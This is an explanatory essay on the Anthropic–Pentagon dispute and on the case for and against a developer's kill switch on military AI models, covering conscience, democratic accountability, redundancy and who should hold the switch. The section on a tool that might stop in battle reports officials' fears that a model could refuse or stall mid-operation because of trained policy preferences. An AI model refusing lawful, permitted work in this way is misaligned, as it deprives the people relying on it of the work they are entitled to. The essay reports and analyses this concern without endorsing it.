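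### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also repeated its claims of retaliation and lack of notice.

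CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians also urged the full court to take the case.

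The petition was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. These cases show that such a reversal is possible, but they are little help in judging how likely it is without a count of the petitions the court denied, and federal appeals courts deny nearly all such petitions.

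In the California case, the government appealed against Lin's March injunction on 2 April. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling, and the appeal was still on hold in August. Lin's final ruling has since replaced the injunction. To overturn that ruling, the government would have to file a new appeal, generally within 60 days under federal rules.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back on the military's networks, because the department has replaced it and Lin herself held that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. Anthropic would regain the right to compete for military contracts and to supply integrators such as Palantir. The department could still drop the next company that refuses an any-lawful-use clause, but it would find it harder to bar that company from other contractors' military work.

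## Arguments for and against a developer's kill switch

The two courts judged how the government had treated Anthropic and did not have to decide whether a developer should be able to stop a model that soldiers depend on. People who debate that question use the word "veto" for several different powers, and a good argument for giving a company one of them may not justify giving it the others.

### Three ways to refuse

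A developer can refuse to sell its model to a military, sell it with limits on its use set in advance, or keep the means to stop it while the military is using it, possibly during an operation. These options differ mainly in how much people already depend on the model. A military that never bought it loses nothing it had, and a commander can plan around a limit that was in the contract from the start. A halt during an operation takes a tool away from people whose lives may depend on it.

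Thayer, who backed the government in court, accepts that a company may decline the military's business, but objects to one that embeds itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, goes further. Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, quotes him as saying that the US government decides whom he can sell to, and that any other position gives executives "de facto control over U.S. foreign policy". By that standard, even Google's decision to leave Project Maven was wrong.

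In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that no private company should be involved in operational decisions (Amodei, 2026). He did claim the power to set two limits, which he said concerned "high-level usage areas".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would turn off its tool if the department broke the rules, but not because it disagreed with a lawful military decision, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*. He also guessed that Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control than we did". If operational control means being able to stop the model, the reverse is true, because OpenAI runs the safeguards around its model, whereas Anthropic could not reach Claude Gov at all.

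### What the developer knows

The safety argument for a developer's switch has four premises:

1. The developer knows about faults in its model that the military cannot see.
2. Some of these faults could kill people, which nobody can undo.
3. Stopping the model would do less harm than letting it run.
4. The military would not stop the model in time by itself, even after a warning.

Amodei relied on the first two in February, when he wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the leading models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Outsiders knew this too. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Maven when Google's staff rebelled against it, wrote in a post that it was "ludicrous" to suggest using any current language model in such a weapon. Marcus reprinted the post in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan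 on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Shanahan also thought Anthropic's limits "reasonable".

Because everyone knows about this weakness before the model enters service, it is a good reason for a limit in the contract but does not justify a kill switch. The reason for a limit also becomes weaker as models improve.

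A switch would help with faults that come to light later. The developer is well placed to find them because it can watch its models fail for thousands of commercial customers. If a model starts confusing two date formats in hospital records, the developer may find out weeks before an intelligence analyst notices the same mistake in a target file. But even developers understand their models poorly. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to its training data or weights the way engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code.

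Whether stopping does less harm depends on what the model is doing at the time. Let *p* be the chance that the fault will kill people, *H* the number it would kill, and *C* the number who would die because the model stopped. If every life counts equally, stopping saves lives on average when

*p × H > C*

Suppose the fault would kill 20 bystanders, and stopping the model would lead to two deaths on average because a base would lose its warning of incoming drones. Stopping is then right only if the chance of the fault is above 10%. If the model is helping to plan a strike that can wait until tomorrow, stopping it would do almost no harm, so even a 1% chance of the fault is enough to justify it.

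The developer may have the better estimate of *p*, but only the commander is likely to know *C*. The developer can send its estimate in a short message, while the commander would have to explain a classified operation to a company. Warning the commander therefore makes more sense than having the developer decide.

As for the fourth premise, warnings do get lost, as the one about the school in Minab did. But a kill switch would help only if the developer knew that nobody had acted on its warning, and on a closed network it probably wouldn't know.

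### Refusing to take part

Another argument for letting developers refuse is that nobody should have to help with something they believe is seriously wrong, and supplying a model is a way of helping. This argument does not depend on the outcome of refusing. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned from OpenAI over its Pentagon deal, saying that surveillance without judges and killing without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that more than 100 Google employees asked their company for limits like Anthropic's. A group of Catholic theologians told the California court that such limits showed "caution, not defiance" (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight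 with the Pentagon*).

Unlike a person, a company has staff who disagree with one another. OpenAI says it will not ask employees to work on the department's projects if they don't want to. This policy protects most objectors without giving the company any say over the military. It gives less protection to an engineer who improves the general model and later learns that the military also uses it.

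Companies may also refuse for ordinary commercial reasons. In Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Daniel Castro of ITIF, a Washington think tank, treats the dispute largely as a disagreement over procurement. He argues that companies decide what to sell and on what conditions, and that the military can buy elsewhere if a product doesn't meet its needs.

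Thayer (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, replies that Anthropic was an experienced seller that chose to work with the Pentagon and could have foreseen this. He also asks what moral high ground Amodei has while building a technology he considers so dangerous. The first objection would be stronger if Anthropic had accepted unrestricted use and later changed its mind, but its contracts had always excluded the two uses. The second concerns Amodei's consistency, but he could be wrong to build powerful AI and still be right not to let anyone use it for mass surveillance.

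A developer's objections of conscience can justify refusing to sell a system or setting limits on its use, but they are a weaker justification for halting one already in use. A surgeon can usually decline to perform a procedure they object to, but after making the first cut they must finish or hand over to a colleague. Amodei similarly offered to keep supplying the department with Anthropic's models at nominal cost, with support from the company's engineers, for as long as the transition took.

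There is an exception when the operation itself is wrong. A soldier ordered to shoot prisoners must refuse at once, however inconvenient the moment. If a developer learned that someone was using its model to pick out civilians to kill, it would have no duty to help complete the operation. But such a use is already a crime, so this exception does not show that a company may stop a lawful operation it dislikes.

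### Who answers for the use of force

Luckey and Thayer conclude that an AI company's executives should not be able to overrule the politicians who decide on the use of force, because voters can remove the politicians but not the executives. Robert Dees, a retired Army major general, agrees, and complains in *A retired general’s warning* (2026) that a few unaccountable firms have "effective veto power" over how the country uses AI. Altman also accepts much of the argument, and has said that unelected company leaders should not have as much power as an elected government.

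Luckey adds that even an innocent-looking term gives a company political power. In Wiblin's (2026) account of Luckey's argument, a company that enforces a ban on targeting innocent civilians has to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, and governments normally make those decisions.

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, replies that Luckey confuses democracy, in which elected officials run the government, with the idea that citizens must do whatever those officials want. He argues that a government that could compel people to work on projects they oppose would be less democratic. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to say the military should use it however it wants. The poll undercuts the claim that such limits defy the public, but it doesn't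 make executives accountable, and people who favour a restriction may still want Congress to write it.

Several people on both sides want Congress to write the rules. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, objects in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* to setting them by "ad hoc haggling". Thayer, who opposed the company, also thinks Congress is the place to discuss surveillance. According to ITIF's summary of his article, Castro would combine statutory limits with a Pentagon doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability. These proposals would settle who should decide in future, but they leave open what a company should do in the years before Congress acts, when "lawful" may include uses that legislators never considered.

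The democratic argument is weak against a company's refusal to sell, since refusing gives the government no orders. It is somewhat stronger against limits on use, but the government can read those before it signs. Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted secretary of defence might even welcome such limits, because they would also restrain a less scrupulous successor. Luckey himself conceded that someone could probably have obtained equivalent limits by "talking about it in exactly the right way", according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). If he is right, how the talks were conducted mattered as much as any principle about democracy.

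The argument is strongest against a halt during an operation, because the company would be reversing a decision that accountable people had already made. Even if a government had agreed to the switch when it bought the model, it would have done so in general terms, perhaps in peacetime, and the company would choose when to use it.

Altman's position is less deferential to the government than it sounds. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reported that he promised OpenAI would not carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution. If Congress legalised such surveillance and the government's lawyers approved it, he would put his company's reading of the Constitution above theirs, at least until a court ruled.

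### A tool that might stop in battle

Emil Michael's main complaint was about reliability. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude. Anthropic called the inquiry routine. According to Ma, Michael said on a podcast that the inquiry made him wonder what would happen if the software went down or "some refusal happened" in the next such raid. *Pentagon Tech Chief Emil Michael Slams Anthropic* (Gairola, 2026) quotes him as saying in the same interview that he needed a partner who was "not going to wig out in the middle". *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (Axios, 2026) reports that other defence officials feared the company might raise questions at critical moments, which Anthropic denied.

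Michael conflated several ways of losing a tool. Software can go down whether or not anyone has a switch. A refusal comes from the model's training and requires no action by the company. He has also complained that Claude has a "different policy preference" built into it, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. That is an objection to trained behaviour, and would apply equally to a company that could not switch off its model.

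A developer's switch adds a risk that backup servers don't cover. If one of ten servers breaks, the other nine can take over, but a developer that withdraws its model stops all ten. The developer is also most likely to withdraw it when an operation is large and controversial, which may be when troops need the model most. A small chance of a halt can therefore matter more than the same chance of a random fault.

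The remedy is a second supplier. Michael said "I need redundancy" when explaining why he wanted every leading company on the same terms. If two models each had a 1% chance of stopping during an operation, for unrelated reasons, both would stop in one operation in 10,000. But the reasons may be related, since a massacre that led one company to halt its model might lead its competitor to do the same.

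### Enemies, investors and governments

Whoever holds a kill switch can lose control of it or come under pressure to use it. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, proposed kill switches for tanks and missiles in 2014, after the Islamic State captured equipment that the United States had given to Iraq. In *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, published in Scientific American, he worried more about an enemy hacking a switch and triggering it at the wrong time than about the switch failing. He thought existing technology could reduce the danger, and pointed to the codes that keep American nuclear weapons locked.

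Codes do not protect against a government that asks the supplier for help. Zittrain's post on Slashdot mentions a report that Margaret Thatcher obtained codes from France to disable Argentina's French-made Exocet missiles during the Falklands War. The story is hard to verify, and any codes had limited effect, since Exocets hit three British ships in that war, but the danger it describes is plausible. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners off two of its models. Days later, Nadella said that the ability to replace one's main model was a test of sovereignty, according to The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms*. A British or Japanese ministry that gave an American developer a switch would in effect be giving one to the US government.

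Investors could press a developer either to use a kill switch or to leave it alone. OpenAI said its Pentagon deal was worth a few million dollars, against annual revenue of over $20 billion. An investor would hardly notice losing that contract but would notice a boycott of ChatGPT, and so might want the company to pull out during a scandal. But the same investor has also seen the government blacklist Anthropic, which expected to lose billions. That gives the investor a strong reason to tell executives never to use the switch, even when they should.

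The technology writer Ben Thompson, quoted in Gruber (2026), argues that if AI is as important as nuclear weapons, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the US military, and the government would have every incentive to destroy a company that tried to dictate terms to it. Wiblin thinks Thompson may well be right about how governments behave, but that this does nothing to justify their behavior. He also points out that a government with this fear would regulate the whole industry, whereas the US government punished one company and signed contracts with its competitors.

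Thompson's worry applies more to a kill switch than to a usage limit, and most of all when there is only one supplier. When Claude was the only leading model on classified networks, a company able to stop it would have had real power over the military, but each company has much less power when there are several suppliers.

### The next supplier in line

One argument against a kill switch is that a halt achieves nothing, and may make things worse, because the military can replace a supplier that refuses. Thayer points out that when Google left Maven, Palantir was ready to take its place. Small Wars Journal makes the same argument about Anthropic and OpenAI, and warns that companies that withdraw leave the work to foreign developers or to competitors "with weaker commitments".

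How true this is depends on timing. A company that refuses to sell gives the military months to find another supplier. A sudden halt leaves a gap until another model has passed its security tests. During that gap, the halt does prevent some uses, but it also puts troops in danger. If a second model is already running, a halt does little damage and has little effect. A developer can't reliably stop forbidden uses without sometimes interrupting legitimate ones unless it can tell them apart.

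A refusal would have more effect if all the suppliers joined it. Employees of Google and OpenAI wrote in an open letter that the Pentagon was trying "to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". Each company may think its own refusal pointless because a competitor will accept, even if a joint refusal would work. Castro mentions a precedent, a group of robot makers that publicly pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose machines. But a government would find it much harder to get around a joint refusal by every leading AI company, which strengthens the democratic objection to it.

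None of this weakens the argument from conscience. Someone who thinks an act is wrong has a reason to refuse to take part, even if someone else is ready to do it instead.

### Responsibility for what a developer does not stop

Altman told OpenAI's staff that they did not get to make operational decisions, according to an ABC News account carried in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. He said they might approve of the strike on Iran and object to the raid on Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Yet OpenAI also says that its contract lets it see how the military uses its models, and Altman has said he would turn them off if the department broke the rules. A company that can see a strike coming and could stop it might seem to share the blame if it does nothing.

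Being able to stop something is not enough to make someone responsible for it. A developer is to blame for failing to stop a use only if:

- it knew about the use, or would have known if it had taken reasonable care;
- it could have stopped the use in time;
- stopping it would not have caused comparable harm;
- it had a duty to act, for example because it supplied the tool or had promised to watch for that kind of misuse.

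Suppose 10,000 soldiers use a hosted model, and one of them uses it to choose targets for an unlawful attack. If the developer has no sign of this, it is not to blame for leaving the model on. But if an engineer on site reports the plan an hour before the attack, the developer has to act, perhaps by suspending that soldier's account or alerting the commander. It would not have to cut off the other 9,999 soldiers, some of whom may be under fire.

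Anthropic could neither see nor stop what anyone did with Claude Gov, so it was not to blame for failing to intervene, but it may still be responsible for supplying the model. Lima-Strong and Hendrix report that four rights groups, including Access Now and the Center for Constitutional Rights, accused the company and the Pentagon of "already jointly committing war crimes" in Iran. The groups argued that Claude produced targets faster than people could check whether attacking them was lawful. Their accusation rests on what Anthropic provided, so it does not depend on whether the company had a kill switch.

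If knowing about misuse and being able to stop it make a company responsible, a cautious company may prefer to have neither the knowledge nor the ability. It could hand over the weights, collect no records and truthfully say it didn't know how the system was used. Deliberately avoiding knowledge should not excuse the company, any more than it excuses a gun dealer who never asks questions. A company that expects a particular misuse at the time of sale must set limits then or decline to sell.

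It is harder to decide whether a developer should be able to halt lawful uses. OpenAI's rule is to leave these to the government. One argument for this is that a supplier that judged every strike would be taking part in all of them. But OpenAI chose the rule, so if its engineers watched a strike that was lawful but plainly disastrous, the commander would carry most of the responsibility and the company would carry some for having decided beforehand not to object.

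### Who else could hold the switch

According to Constantin, on 10 October 2026 Nadella called for an emergency brake that would let an authorised person halt a model at any moment, even during a task. He would treat every advanced model like a powerful employee who might make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control. He wants the controls on what a model can do to be outside the model, every important action to leave a record that nobody can alter, and no important result to depend on a single model.

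Nadella argued for nearly the opposite of a developer's kill switch. He advised companies that use AI to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". In his view, a supplier's assurances do not relieve the customer of responsibility, so the authorised person should answer to the customer. In a military, the authorised person would be a commander or someone the commander appoints.

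The Washington Examiner opinion article *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch* applies the same idea to the Pentagon. It proposes giving the government the contractual and technical power to stop a model, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one, and keep operating if its relationship with the supplier fails. Dees would also have the government invest in open models that it and its allies can inspect and run without a supplier's permission.

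A commander's switch works well against faults, because the commander knows what else would stop if the system were shut off and can weigh that against the danger. It is useless against misuse that the commander ordered. If an agency decides to track Americans in bulk, for example, the person with the authority to stop the model wants the results.

A contract could instead give the switch to both the developer and the military, but it would have to say whether stopping takes one of them or both. Suppose each would wrongly stop the model in 1% of operations where it should run, and would wrongly leave it running in 20% of those where it should stop. If their mistakes are independent, the two rules work out like this:

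| | Wrongly stops | Wrongly keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| One party alone | 1% | 20% |
| Either party can stop the model | About 2% | 4% |
| Both must agree to stop it | 0.01% | 36% |

Requiring both the developer and the military to agree to a halt protects troops from a nervous company, but it also lets the military block any halt. Letting either one stop the model catches more real problems, but it gives the developer the power that Michael feared. Nuclear forces require two people to agree before a launch because a mistaken launch is a greater danger than a failure to launch. With an AI model in wartime, it is often unclear whether stopping or continuing is more dangerous.

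An independent body would be accountable to neither the company nor the commander. Zittrain considered giving his switch to the UN Security Council, but expected that disagreeing members would usually veto its use. A national body could act more easily. The United States already has a court that reviews secret foreign intelligence surveillance, and in an emergency the government can start surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days. A similar court could review a bulk search that lasts months, but it could not rule on a missile launch within 20 seconds.

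The parties could also agree in advance on the conditions for a halt. The contract might require the targeting copy to stop if a joint test finds an error rate above 2%, or if the department's inspector general confirms a forbidden use. Whoever switches off the model would then be carrying out a decision the government had already made, which answers much of the democratic objection. Somebody still has to decide whether the conditions have been met, and Altman's promise to turn the tool off if the department breaks the rules apparently leaves that judgment to OpenAI. CFR's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* argues that OpenAI's only means of enforcing its contract is its freedom to walk away, and the government punished Anthropic for relying on the same freedom.

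A developer that only wants to stop taking part does not need a kill switch, because it can give notice and help the customer move to another supplier. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's contract did not let it cut the military off suddenly. A six-month wind-down would protect operations and let the company act on its conscience, but a use the company considers intolerable could continue for those six months unless the contract required that use to stop immediately.

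| Arrangement | If the model is faulty | If the government misuses it | Risk to an operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's switch | Quick, once the commander knows | Little help | Low |
| Either party can stop it | Quick, once either knows | Helps if the developer can see the misuse | High |
| Both must agree | Slower, and either can block it | The military can block it | Very low |
| Independent body | Usually too slow | Suits long-running uses such as surveillance | Low, if it stays out of live operations |
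| Agreed conditions | Quick, if someone can check them | Covers only the misuse they foresaw | Moderate, but known in advance |
| Notice and wind-down | Too slow | Misuse may continue during the notice period | Low |

A contract could combine several of these. A commander would have the power to halt the system if it malfunctioned, judges with security clearance would review surveillance, and the developer could withdraw on six months' notice. Under such a contract, the developer could not stop an operation by itself. If its engineers saw a crime on a closed network, they could report it and refuse to go on working, as a soldier or a civil servant could.
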